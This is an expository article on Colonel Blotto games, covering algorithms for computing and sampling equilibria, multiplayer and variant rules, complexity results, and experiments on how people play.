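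The player can make this choice without listing the divisions, because a division's weight is the product of separate weights for its forces. Let wₙ(j) be the weight for sending j troops to battlefield n, and let fₙ(t) be the total weight of all the ways to divide t troops among the first n battlefields. Then

fₙ(t) = wₙ(0)fₙ₋₁(t) + wₙ(1)fₙ₋₁(t − 1) + … + wₙ(t)fₙ₋₁(0).

With these totals, the player can draw the forces one battlefield at a time with the right probabilities. Calculating the totals exactly takes on the order of T²n operations per round. Beaglehole and colleagues reduced this by approximating each fₙ with a piecewise constant function with few pieces, so the time depends on the logarithm of T.

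In the table, ε is the most a player could gain by deviating, and L is the largest reward in the game.

| Method | Equilibrium | What the running time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadinejad and colleagues | Exact | T¹²n⁴ according to Behnezhad and colleagues, T¹³n¹⁴ according to Beaglehole and colleagues |
| Behnezhad and colleagues | Exact | The time to solve a linear program with about T²n variables and constraints |
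| Beaglehole and colleagues | Within ε | L⁷n⁴(log T)⁴/ε⁶, or L²Tn²/ε² when T is at most about n² |

The two running-time estimates for the method of Ahmadinejad and colleagues differ widely, but both are too long to be practical. With 100 troops, T¹² alone is 10²⁴. The sampling method is best suited to large armies on few battlefields when an approximate answer is enough. Making the answer ten times more accurate can multiply the sampling method's running time by a million.

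### Exact sampling with divisible troops

If troops are divisible and no battlefield is worth more than b/2, the marginals are already known and only need to be coupled. Perchet and colleagues coupled them approximately by reducing the problem to at most four random forces, rounding those to a grid, and adjusting a table of joint probabilities until it nearly matched the required marginals. The running time grows with n² + 1/ε⁴ and does not depend on army sizes or battlefield values.

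Bichler and Ghosh replaced the approximate step with exact formulas and reduced the time for each draw to a multiple of n. No method can grow more slowly, because just writing down the n forces takes that long. Their sampler has four steps:

1. Decide at random which battlefields to contest, leaving at most one undecided.
2. Combine the contested battlefields into at most three groups, none of which can ever need more than the whole army.
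3. Draw a total force for each group, and one for the undecided battlefield if there is one, so that they add up to the army.
4. Divide each group's force among its battlefields in proportion to their values.

The first step considers two battlefields at a time. In the game with armies of 60 and 40, the weaker player contests each battlefield with probability 2/3. When the two battlefields are worth 4 and 3, the player commits to the first with probability 3/7 and lowers the chance of contesting the second to 2/9. Otherwise, the player commits to the second and lowers the chance of contesting the first to 5/12. The average total force on the two battlefields is 23.3 in either case, and the overall chance of contesting each one is still 2/3. The player then pairs the undecided battlefield with another and repeats the step.

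Three groups are always enough because the maximum forces on the contested battlefields add up to at most twice the army. The player fills one group at a time and starts a new one when the next battlefield would bring the group's total maximum above the size of the army. The maximums of any two consecutive groups therefore add up to more than one army, so those of four groups would add up to more than two, which exceeds the limit.

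To couple three forces, the player chooses one of at most seven line segments with the right probabilities and then picks a random point on it. Every point on the segments is an allocation of the whole army. The two-segment strategy for three equal battlefields works the same way. For four forces, Bichler and Ghosh either join two three-force couplings or have the player first decide whether to contest the undecided battlefield, depending on the case.

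### Why a fine grid is not enough

When the most valuable battlefield is worth more than b/2, the General Lotto marginals don't help. Bichler and Ghosh show that using one of the algorithms above instead, with a divisible army treated as many small whole troops, can fail however small the troops are.

Their example has two equal battlefields and b = 2/3. Suppose the stronger player has 30 whole troops and the weaker player has 20. In one equilibrium, the weaker player chooses (0,20), (10,10) or (20,0) with equal probability, and the stronger player uses the four divisions in the table. The last three columns give the weaker player's share of the battlefields for three possible replies.

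| Stronger player's division | Probability | Against (9,11) | Against (10,10) | Against (9.5,10.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (9,21) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (11,19) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (20,10) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (21,9) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The weaker player can earn at most 1/3 of the total value by replying in whole troops. Splitting a troop raises this to 5/12.

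The gain comes from turning ties into wins. The stronger player often sends 9 troops to the first battlefield, and equally often sends 10 to the second. If troops can be split, the weaker player can beat both forces with an army of 20 by sending 9.5 troops to the first battlefield and 10.5 to the second. With whole troops, beating both would take 10 + 11 = 21, so the weaker player can only beat one and tie the other. Winning instead of tying is worth a quarter of the total value, and the tie occurs a third of the time, so the gain is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of the total value.

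Dividing the armies into smaller troops does not help. With 3,000 troops against 2,000, the stronger player can send 999, 1,001, 2,000 or 2,001 to the first battlefield with the same four probabilities. This is again an equilibrium in whole troops, and the weaker player again gains 1/12 by sending 999.5. The extra force needed to break the tie is now tiny relative to the armies, but the tie is just as likely as before.

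The same game in whole troops also has equilibria without this weakness. With 30 troops against 20, the stronger player can choose (5,25), (15,15) or (25,5) with equal probability, which guarantees 2/3 of the battlefields on average, even if the opponent can use fractions of a troop. But an algorithm that looks for any equilibrium of the whole-troop game may return one with the weakness.

### An approximation for any armies and values

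Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme avoids this problem by giving the two sides different sets of allocations. It computes each player's strategy separately, limiting that player to a finite set of candidate allocations and allowing the opponent a larger set of responses, which includes forces slightly above those in the candidate allocations.

A finite set of candidates is enough because a nearly optimal strategy can be rounded with little loss. We can divide the distribution of force sizes it sends to a battlefield into, say, 100 equally likely parts and round every force down to the bottom of its part. Rounding down never breaks the budget. It also changes the chance that the force is at or below any given level by at most 1%, so the opponent gains at most 1% of the total value, however many troops the rounding removes.

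The nearly optimal strategy is not known in advance, so the algorithm cannot calculate these rounded forces directly. Bichler and Ghosh prove that fractions with denominators below a known limit can replace them. These fractions preserve the order of the forces on each battlefield and which combinations of forces each player has enough troops for. The algorithm can therefore specify the candidates from the battlefield values and army sizes alone.

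Against a finite set of forces, the opponent's only useful choices at each level are to match it or exceed it slightly. A combination of choices is feasible if the levels add up to no more than the opponent's army, or to strictly less if the opponent exceeds any of them. The response set contains one allocation for each feasible combination, so it always includes a best reply from the original game. In the example with 20 troops, exceeding 9 on one battlefield and 10 on the other is feasible because 19 is less than 20. The response set therefore includes a division such as (9.5, 10.5), which is not on the grid.

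Both sets are far too large to list. The algorithm simulates repeated play, as Beaglehole and colleagues do, but it adjusts marginals instead of complete allocations. Those marginals might not fit the budget, so in each round a dynamic program also selects an allocation within budget for each side. Penalties grow wherever the marginals drift from the selected allocations, which keeps the two close. A player's final strategy is to choose at random from the list of allocations selected for them, all of which are within budget.

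For any ε, the algorithm finds a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain more than ε of the total value by switching strategies, even to one that splits troops. To save time, it first replaces large numbers of low-value battlefields with about 1/ε representative ones. With n battlefields, the running time grows roughly as n + m²/ε⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the smaller of n and 1/ε. Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to help improve this bound.

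For a fixed ε, the time is therefore nearly proportional to the number of battlefields. But high accuracy takes much more computation. With at least 100 battlefields and ε = 0.01, m²/ε⁵ is 10¹⁴, and halving ε multiplies it by up to 128. For a player who can settle for a few divisions, *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (2019) gives algorithms that find a nearly optimal mixture of at most c divisions in polynomial time when c is fixed.

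## More than two players and other rules for winning

With more than two players, the player with the largest force on a battlefield wins it, and players tied for the largest force split the battlefield's value equally. The total payoff is still constant, but the game no longer has a single value.

Suppose three players with equal, divisible armies compete for two equal battlefields. In one equilibrium, two players send everything to the first battlefield and the third sends everything to the second. The third player wins the second battlefield, the other two split the first equally, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In another equilibrium, each player sends everything to a battlefield chosen at random and gets 2/3 of a battlefield on average.

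Different equilibria therefore give a player different payoffs. Combining strategies from different equilibria also may not produce an equilibrium. Each of the three players sends everything to the first battlefield in some equilibrium, but if all three do so at once, any of them could gain by moving to the second.

### Equal armies and any number of players

In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020) found equilibria for k players, each with a divisible army of size 1. They started from General Lotto, which Myerson solved in 1993 for many players and equal battlefields.

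Let F(x) be the chance that one opponent sends less than x to a battlefield. A force of x must beat all k − 1 opponents, so it wins with probability F(x)ᵏ⁻¹. As in the two-player game, moving troops between battlefields should gain nothing, so this probability has to rise in a straight line. If battlefield i is worth vᵢ and the values add up to 1, the solution is

F(x) = (x / kvᵢ)^(1/(k − 1)), for x between 0 and kvᵢ.

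A force of x then wins with probability at most x/(kvᵢ) and earns at most x/k on average. A whole army earns at most 1/k of the total value, an equal share. With two players, the formula gives the uniform distribution again.

Adding players makes the forces much more uneven. The table is for armies of 100 divisible troops on ten equal battlefields, where the average force is always 10.

| Players | Largest force | Median force | Chance of sending less than one troop |
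|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 30 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 50 | 3.1 | 38% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 60% |

With ten players, a force of 10 beats any one opponent 77% of the time, but it beats all nine only 10% of the time. Players therefore nearly abandon most battlefields and send large forces to a few.

Adding equal battlefields has the opposite effect in absolute terms. The largest force is k/n of the army, which shrinks as n grows, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe the forces as becoming more evenly spread. But the distribution relative to the average force stays the same, and the largest force is always k times the average.

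### Making the forces add up

These marginals can fit the budget only if no battlefield is worth more than 1/k of the total, because otherwise the largest force would exceed the army. For any number of players, Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave a coupling that works if the battlefields can form k groups of equal total value:

1. Draw k independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1/(k − 1).
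2. Divide each number by their sum, which gives k shares that add up to 1. (These shares have a Dirichlet distribution.)
3. Send one share of the army to each group, and divide it among the group's battlefields in proportion to their values.

This covers five players on ten equal battlefields, for example, but not three players on four.

With three players, a different construction works whenever no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total. If there are three equal battlefields, each player picks a random point on a sphere of radius 1 centred at the origin and sends each battlefield the square of a different coordinate. The squares add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem. Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, by the result of Archimedes used in the disk solution, so its square is less than x with probability √x, which is the required distribution.

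With more battlefields, the player assigns each one an arrow from the origin, whose squared length is 3vᵢ. The force on a battlefield is the square of the dot product between its arrow and the random point. For four equal battlefields, the arrows can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a point (x, y, z) gives the forces

(x + y + z)²/4, (x − y − z)²/4, (y − x − z)²/4 and (z − x − y)²/4.

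The point (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), for example, gives about 0.694, 0.028, 0.028 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

To find suitable arrows for other values, the algorithm starts with three perpendicular arrows of length 1 and gives the remaining battlefields arrows of length zero. Each step then rotates two arrows into each other so that at least one reaches its correct length. The algorithm takes at most n steps and never changes the total of the forces.

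The construction works because a sphere looks the same from every direction. With four or more players, the corresponding surface is not round, so rotating the arrows would change the marginals. Boix-Adserà and colleagues left this case open when the number of equal battlefields is not a multiple of the number of players.

### At most one troop per battlefield

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also introduced Boolean Blotto, in which each player has a whole number of troops and can send at most one to each battlefield. Players who send a troop to a battlefield share its value equally. If nobody does, all the players share it.

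With two players, contesting a battlefield of value v always raises a player's payoff by v/2. The payoff rises from v/2 to v if the opponent stays away, and from 0 to v/2 if the opponent is there. Each player should therefore contest the most valuable battlefields.

With three players, the gain from sending troops to a battlefield worth v depends on how many opponents do the same. It is 2v/3 if neither does, v/2 if one does and v/3 if both do. Players therefore have a reason to avoid crowded battlefields.

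Suppose three players each have one troop, and there are two battlefields worth 3 and 2. If each opponent chooses the more valuable one with probability p, contesting it gains 2 − p on average, and contesting the other gains 2(1 + p)/3. The two gains are equal when p = 0.8. With four players, p falls to about 0.68, and it approaches 0.6, the more valuable battlefield's share of the total, as the number of players grows. If the less valuable battlefield were worth 1.5 or less, three players would all ignore it.

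Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a unique symmetric equilibrium exists for any battlefield values when there are at least three players with equal armies. A player can couple their choices across battlefields using one random number. Suppose a player with two troops should contest four battlefields with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The player lays intervals of these lengths end to end, from 0 to 2, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and contests the two battlefields whose intervals contain u and u + 1. If u = 0.3, these are the first and second, and if u = 0.9, they are the second and fourth.

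### Why equilibria become hard to compute

In those games, the players agree about what each battlefield is worth. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, September 2026) proves that when they disagree, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with many players and whole troops. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give a fast way to find equilibria in any two-player game with arbitrary payoffs, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

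The hardness result holds even if every player has only three troops. A player can divide three troops among 100 battlefields in only 171,700 ways, so the difficulty does not come from the number of strategies. The result applies to finding strategies from which no player can gain more than c/N by switching, where N is the number of players, c is a small constant and payoffs run from 0 to 1.

The proof turns a logical circuit, which may contain loops, into a Blotto game. Each variable in the circuit becomes a player with three troops who values two battlefields equally. The player sends one troop to each and chooses where to put the third, so (2,1) represents 0 and (1,2) represents 1.

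Other players, with one or two troops each, connect the variables. If one of them has a single troop on a battlefield where a variable's player usually sends two, that player cannot win there and moves elsewhere, which makes other players move too. Some of these end up on a battlefield that belongs to another variable, whose player must then send two troops there to win it outright instead of sharing it. One variable's value therefore determines another's, and an equilibrium of the game gives consistent values for the whole circuit.

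Unlike the two-player games that linear programming solves quickly, this game has many players, and they value the battlefields differently. Together, these differences remove the constant-sum property that the linear programs depend on. The proof uses both differences, and Bichler and Ghosh leave open whether either alone would make the problem hard. They also leave open the case in which a fixed number of players value the battlefields differently.

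If each player has one troop, an equilibrium without randomness exists, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The case of two troops is open. But the one-troop game also becomes hard if the tie rules favour some players over others, even with identical values.

Exact equilibria can also have irrational probabilities. Bichler and Ghosh give a three-player example in which one player has three troops and the other two have one each. In one equilibrium, the player with three troops chooses (0,1,2) with probability (√8689 − 73)/70, or about 0.289, and (0,2,1) otherwise. This game happens to have an equilibrium with rational probabilities too, whereas a two-player constant-sum game with rational payoffs always has one.

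A weaker kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, remains easier to reach. In it, the players' choices may depend on one another, and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed division of troops. Repeated play can approximate such an equilibrium efficiently in many Blotto games.

### Early experiments with up to five players

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) used Blotto to test learning methods being developed for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game with simultaneous moves. Blotto also requires simultaneous choices among many options, but it was small enough that the researchers could measure how far the players were from equilibrium. The Blotto experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

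In one version of the game with more than two players, the player who wins the most battlefields receives +1, and the losers share −1. Players who tie for the most battlefields share the +1, but if everyone ties, each player receives 0.

| Players | Troops each | Battlefields | Divisions per player | Combinations of divisions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 496 | 246,016 |
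| 2 | 15 | 4 | 816 | 665,856 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3,003 | 9,018,009 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 287,496 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 45 | 4,100,625 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 17,210,368 |

They compared several ways of improving a strategy:

- In iterated best response, each player replies to the opponents' latest strategy. With ten troops a side on three battlefields, this made no progress, because each new strategy was a single division that an opponent could beat.
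- Choosing at random among equally good replies made the strategies less exploitable, but they still did not improve over time.
- In fictitious play, each player replies to the average of the opponents' past strategies. This moved steadily towards equilibrium in the two-player game, and the three-player results looked similar.
- Sampled best response tests a few random divisions against a few samples of the opponents' play and picks the best. It avoids checking every division against every combination.

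In four two-player games of increasing size, combining fictitious play with sampling reached a moderate level of accuracy 1,203 to 2,834 times faster than exact fictitious play, and the advantage grew with the size of the game. With ten troops a side on six battlefields, it took one second to reach an accuracy that took the exact method over three hours.

With more than two players, fictitious play need not approach a Nash equilibrium, so Anthony and colleagues measured the distance to a coarse correlated equilibrium. The sampled method eventually stopped improving, and the exact method could overtake it given enough time. The exact method took over 10,000 seconds to do so in the five-player game and had not done so after 25,000 seconds in the four-player game.

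Sampling also improved iterated best response, in which each player replies to the opponent's latest strategy. The exact version had made no progress, but the sampled version gave results comparable to fictitious play with sampling. The randomness in the samples kept the players from settling on one predictable division of troops.

### Winning a majority

With two players, rewarding the player who wins the most battlefields is the same as using the majority payoff. With four or more battlefields, this rule changes which risks are worth taking.

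Suppose each player has six troops for four battlefields, and the opponent is equally likely to choose (4,1,1,0) or (1,3,2,0). The table compares two replies.

| Reply | Against (4,1,1,0) | Against (1,3,2,0) | Average battlefields won minus lost | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| (0,2,3,1) | Wins 3–1 | Ties 2–2 | +1 | 1/2 |
| (1,1,3,1) | Wins 2–1 | Wins 2–1 | +1 | 1 |

Both replies are optimal when the payoff counts battlefields, since no other division averages more than +1. Under the majority payoff, (1,1,3,1) is better. The third battlefield that (0,2,3,1) wins in the first case adds nothing because the game is already won, and the same troops would be more useful in the second case.

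With five battlefields, a strategy that is unbeatable when the payoff counts battlefields can lose under the majority payoff. One such strategy for Blotto(10,5) sends two troops to every battlefield with probability 1/6 and otherwise plays (4,4,2,0,0) in random order. An opponent who always plays (3,3,3,1,0) breaks even against it on battlefields, on average, but wins 5/12 of the games and loses 4/12, because their wins are narrower than their losses.

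When a player wins by taking a majority of battlefields, the marginal distributions of troops on each battlefield no longer determine the score, so a player has to choose the whole joint distribution. A mixed equilibrium still exists when troops come in whole units, but the compact linear programs that add up scores by battlefield do not apply.

### Battlefields won by lottery

In standard Blotto, even a slightly larger force is certain to win a battlefield. In lottery Blotto, forces of x and y win a battlefield with probabilities x/(x + y) and y/(x + y). If neither player sends troops there, each wins with probability 1/2.

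This removes the reason for secrecy when troops are divisible. A small extra force now brings only a small gain, and each additional troop on a battlefield adds less than the one before. In equilibrium, both players divide their armies in proportion to the battlefields' values.

For example, suppose armies of 60 and 30 meet on three battlefields worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The players send (30,20,10) and (15,10,5), so the weaker player wins each battlefield with probability 1/3 and earns 2 of the 6 points on average. If the weaker player moved five troops from the first battlefield to the third, it would earn only about 1.92 points.

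The lottery helps the weaker player. With armies of 1 and b, the weaker player gets a share of b/(1 + b), compared with at most b/2 in the standard game with three or more equal battlefields. At b = 0.5, the share rises from at most 25% to 33%.

When troops can't be split, players may have to randomize again, because they may not be able to divide their forces in proportion. With three troops against one on two equal battlefields, the stronger player must randomize between (2,1) and (1,2). Otherwise, the opponent would always attack the battlefield with one defender. Each player's total score is still the sum of its scores on the battlefields, so the linear program of Behnezhad and colleagues can solve the game.

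### Troops that cost something to use

*Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) defines each player's payoff as their score on the battlefields minus the cost of the troops they send. The cost can depend on the total number of troops and on where they go. One player's cost is not a gain for the other, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Two steps turn it back into an ordinary Blotto game with whole troops:

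1. Add the opponent's costs to each player's payoff. This makes the game zero-sum without changing the equilibria, because players cannot affect their opponent's costs.
2. Treat unused troops as if they went to an extra battlefield, where the payoff is the money saved.

The result is a game with fixed armies and n + 1 battlefields, so the existing linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Kaźmierowski solved a game with 50 troops a side and 30 battlefields in about 15 seconds on a laptop when every troop had the same cost.

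The equilibrium strategies remain interchangeable, but the payoffs can vary. Suppose each player has two troops for two battlefields, each troop costs 1, and players score +1 for each battlefield they win and −1 for each they lose. Any mixture of (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) is an equilibrium strategy, and no equilibrium strategy uses (2,0) or (0,2). If both players play (0,0), each gets 0. If both play (1,1), they tie on both battlefields and each gets −2. A player who switches between these strategies changes only the opponent's payoff.

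Kaźmierowski also computed how many troops players use when the armies are equal and every troop costs c. In games with three to five battlefields and up to 50 troops a side, the results fit a pattern that he states as a hypothesis. If 1/c is not a whole number, each player rounds it down, multiplies it by the number of battlefields, and uses that many troops, or the whole army if that is smaller. With four battlefields, 40 troops a side and a cost of 0.4, for example, 1/c is 2.5, so each player uses 2 × 4 = 8 troops. If 1/c is a whole number and the army is large enough, different equilibria use different numbers of troops.

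A lower cost per troop can raise a player's total cost, because players may respond by using more troops. The eight troops cost 3.2 in total. At a cost of 2/11 per troop, about 0.18, each player uses 20 troops, which cost about 3.6. With equal armies and symmetric play, neither player gains on the battlefields on average, so both would be better off if neither sent any troops.

### A further game on each battlefield

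In standard Blotto, troop numbers alone decide who wins each battlefield. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) adds a second level, a separate zero-sum game on each battlefield with payoffs that depend on how many troops each player sent there. For example, a political party might first divide its money among states and then decide how to spend it within each one.

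One overall payoff adds up the expected results of all the battlefields. Another counts only the battlefield with the worst expected result for the maximising player, which suits a defender who is only as safe as their weakest site.

When troops come in whole units and each player's payoff is the sum of the results on the battlefields, an equilibrium always exists. The players randomise over how they divide their troops and over their later moves, and a linear program can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Afiouni and colleagues tested this on games in which the players could also double the stakes on each battlefield and a lottery decided the winner. With 125 troops against 70 on 35 battlefields, the linear program took about 80 minutes, while an approximate method based on repeated play took two minutes.

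The game may have no equilibrium if only the worst battlefield counts, even when troops cannot be divided and no further game follows. Suppose there are two battlefields and each player has one troop. The defender sends theirs to the first battlefield with probability p, and the attacker with probability q. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the defender's expected scores are p − q on the first battlefield and q − p on the second. The worse of these is −|p − q|.

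The defender therefore wants to match the attacker's probability, and the attacker wants to choose one as far from the defender's as possible. At any pair of probabilities, at least one player would rather change theirs. The defender can guarantee a payoff of at least −1/2 by choosing p = 1/2, but the attacker can only guarantee that the defender gets at most 0. Nash's theorem does not apply, because the payoff is the worst of two averages instead of an average over outcomes.

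An equilibrium does exist if only the defender divides whole troops and both players then fight the battlefield games.

With divisible troops, Afiouni and colleagues let players randomise their moves on the battlefields but not their division of the army. If both players divide troops, an equilibrium may then fail to exist under either payoff. If only the defender does, the two payoffs differ:

- With the sum, an equilibrium may fail to exist, because one fixed division does not keep the attacker guessing. It does exist if each battlefield's payoff is proportional to the defender's troops there.
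- With the worst battlefield, an equilibrium exists if payoffs change continuously with the defender's troops and extra troops never hurt. Moving troops from the best division would weaken some battlefield, so the defender has no reason to change it.

The printed theorem for the worst-battlefield payoff requires only continuity, which is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose the defender sends a share s of the army to the first battlefield, and the attacker chooses whether the defender's payoff there is s² or (1 − s)². The second battlefield always pays the defender 10, so the first is always the worst. The defender can guarantee only 1/4, by choosing s = 1/2, while the attacker cannot hold the defender's payoff below 1/2. There is again no equilibrium unless the defender can randomise over divisions.

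## How people play Blotto

An equilibrium strategy in Blotto is usually a random choice among many ways to divide the troops, each with a specific probability. A person entering a tournament submits just one division, and its score depends on what everyone else submits.

In *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) ran two online tournaments in which each player divided 120 troops among six battlefields. A tied battlefield counted as a loss for both players. The entrants were 4,605 students from game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each entry was matched against every other entry in its tournament, and its score was the average number of battlefields it won per match. The winners' only reward was having their names announced.

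### Common divisions and the winning one

Two different people won the two tournaments with the same division, (2,31,31,31,23,2). It averaged 3.83 battlefields against the students, and none of the 234 million possible divisions would have done better. The table shows how it fared against the students' nine most common choices.

| Division | Share of students | Its average score | Battlefields it lost to the winner |
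|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (20,20,20,20,20,20) | 11.4% | 2.33 | 4 |
| (30,30,30,30,0,0) | 4.4% | 2.87 | 5 |
| (0,0,30,30,30,30) | 3.4% | 2.97 | 4 |
| (120,0,0,0,0,0) | 1.9% | 0.98 | 5 |
| (21,21,21,21,21,15) | 1.5% | 3.19 | 4 |
| (24,24,24,24,24,0) | 1.4% | 3.08 | 4 |
| (0,30,30,30,30,0) | 1.3% | 2.93 | 5 |
| (40,40,40,0,0,0) | 1.2% | 2.76 | 3 |
| (0,24,24,24,24,24) | 1.0% | 3.16 | 4 |

The winning reader later explained that they had decided to give up two battlefields, but sent two troops to each in case opponents had sent one or none. They sent 31 troops to each of three others to beat anyone who sent 30, and chose battlefields at the edges as their weak ones.

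These small adjustments matter a great deal. Against (30,30,30,30,0,0), the winning division wins five battlefields, while the similar division (0,30,30,30,30,0) wins only one and ties four.

### Reasoning about features

Arad and Rubinstein argue that people cannot compare millions of ways to divide their troops, so they choose a few features separately and then find a division that has them. For two of these features, people seem to reason in steps, starting from an obvious choice and asking what would beat it.

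One feature of a strategy is how many battlefields it reinforces, which Arad and Rubinstein define as sending a battlefield more than 20 troops. The obvious starting point is the even split, which reinforces none. Sending 24 troops to each of five battlefields beats the even split on five, and sending 30 to each of four beats that allocation on four. The next step is less clear, because sending 40 to each of three wins only three battlefields against any of these allocations.

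| Battlefields reinforced | Share of students | Average score | Median time to decide |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 113 seconds |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 | 182 seconds |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 | 192 seconds |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 | 189 seconds |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 | 163 seconds |
| 1 | 12% | 1.73 | 149 seconds |

Players can also try to outguess each other on the last digit of a force. Round numbers come to mind first, so a player who expects an opponent to send 30 can send 31, and one who expects 31 can send 32. Among the students, 62% of all forces ended in 0, 10% in 1 and 3% in 2.

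Players also have to decide which battlefields to reinforce. This choice has no single obvious starting point, and Arad and Rubinstein found no step-by-step pattern in it, but they found that people favoured the middle. Students left the two middle battlefields empty 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the first and 22% for the last. The edges therefore took fewer troops to win, and both winners took advantage of this.

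The decision times fit this account, since the even split was the quickest choice. The newspaper readers' choices in an earlier game also support it. In that game, each player asked for between 91 and 100 shekels and received that amount, plus a bonus of 100 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Requests of 99, 98 and 97 correspond to one, two and three steps of reasoning from 100. Of the readers who later reinforced four or five battlefields in Blotto, 55–56% had made one of these requests, compared with 35% of those who chose the even split.

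This is only a correlation, and it would also appear if some people think harder in general. The earlier game may also have encouraged readers to think in steps. Readers reinforced four or five battlefields more often than the students, who had not played that game. Arad and Rubinstein acknowledge that their method leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the features and starting points.

### An equilibrium set that excludes very little

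Nobody had analysed the equilibria of this game when Arad and Rubinstein published their results. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski found one in 2024. The player draws a number x from 0 to 40, all equally likely, and sends

(x, 40 − x, x, 40 − x, x, 40 − x).

Each battlefield then receives every force from 0 to 40 equally often. An opponent's force of y, up to 40, wins with probability y/41 and ties with probability 1/41. Losing ties therefore hurts the opponent equally for every such force and gives them no reason to prefer one over another. Sending 41 troops would rule out a tie, but the extra troop would have added just as much to the chance of winning another battlefield. Each player wins 120/41, or about 2.93, battlefields on average.

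They can do slightly better in a different equilibrium. If they use Hart's distributions, with one player sending only even numbers of troops and the other only odd numbers, they never tie and each wins three battlefields on average.

Many other strategies are also in equilibrium. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski proved that every division with at most 40 troops on each battlefield belongs to some equilibrium strategy. There are 63,738,149 such divisions, or 27% of the total.

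The tournament winner shows how the proof works. Suppose a player groups the battlefields into three pairs and splits 40 troops at random within each pair, independently. This mixture is also an equilibrium strategy. It uses these two divisions equally often:

(2,38,31,9,23,17) and (9,31,9,31,38,2).

The player can replace them with

(2,31,31,31,23,2) and (9,38,9,9,38,17).

Each battlefield still receives the same two forces, so the marginals do not change. The new mixture is therefore still an equilibrium strategy, and it now includes the winning division.

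Divisions that use only one or two battlefields are never part of an equilibrium, because they win at most two battlefields, while the equilibrium mixture guarantees an average of at least 2.93 against any opponent. But only 1,791 divisions are of this kind. It is not known whether others, such as (60,30,30,0,0,0), can be part of an equilibrium.

Game theorists often narrow a large set of equilibria by removing weakly dominated strategies. A division is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Here, no division of all 120 troops is weakly dominated by another. Against any alternative, the original division wins at least one battlefield, while the alternative ties itself on all of them and scores zero. This holds even for (120,0,0,0,0,0), although (115,1,1,1,1,1) dominates it when players split tied battlefields. Mixed strategies do weakly dominate divisions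 that put all troops on one or two battlefields, but no equilibrium uses them anyway.

### What long-run learning predicts

To get a more definite prediction, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated 50 million rounds of fictitious play, in which players respond to each other's past choices. They ignored the order of the battlefields, which left 436,140 ways to divide the troops. The final mixture used 11,008 of them.

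The even split came first, as it did among people. Four other popular choices were in the top 30: five 24s and a zero came 8th, three 40s came 12th, four 30s came 19th, and five 21s with a 15 came 30th. The tournament winner came 272nd, and sending all 120 troops to one battlefield did not appear.

Many popular choices rank surprisingly high among the hundreds of thousands of possible divisions, but the ranking matches people's preferences only roughly. For example, 11.2% of students put 30 troops on each of any four battlefields, almost as many as chose the even split. The participants also played only once, so they could not learn through fictitious play. Because this game is not zero-sum, fictitious play also need not approach an equilibrium.

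### What a tournament can reveal

One person's choice provides almost no evidence for or against equilibrium play, because eight of the nine divisions in the first table belong to some equilibrium strategy. These eight include the even split, which did badly.

The choices of a whole population are more informative. In equilibrium, every division of troops that players use must earn the same average score, since otherwise players could gain by switching. The students' scores ranged from about 1 to 3.83, so their play as a group was far from equilibrium. They also sent 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 troops to a battlefield about 60% of the time. In the equilibrium with uniform marginals, players would choose one of these five numbers only 12% of the time.

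Equilibrium play does not take full advantage of predictable opponents. The winning division of troops earned almost one battlefield more than the equilibrium guarantee by exploiting opponents' use of round numbers and their neglect of the battlefields at the edges.

### Unequal armies in the laboratory

People who play repeatedly come closer to what the theory predicts, at least on average. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) gave one player 200 troops and the other 120 to divide among eight equal battlefields. The 128 participants, all Purdue University students, played 15 rounds for money. Half met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and the other half kept the same one. Players could assign troops in half units, and the player with 200 troops won ties.

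Here b = 0.6, so in Roberson's solution both players send up to 50 troops to each battlefield, and the weaker player sends none to a given battlefield 40% of the time. The predicted shares of the battlefields are 70% for the stronger player and 30% for the weaker.

The observed shares were 71% and 29%. As predicted, the weaker players often abandoned some battlefields, while the stronger players usually covered them all. Only 0.5% of forces were larger than 50. But both sides used very small and fairly large forces more often than predicted.

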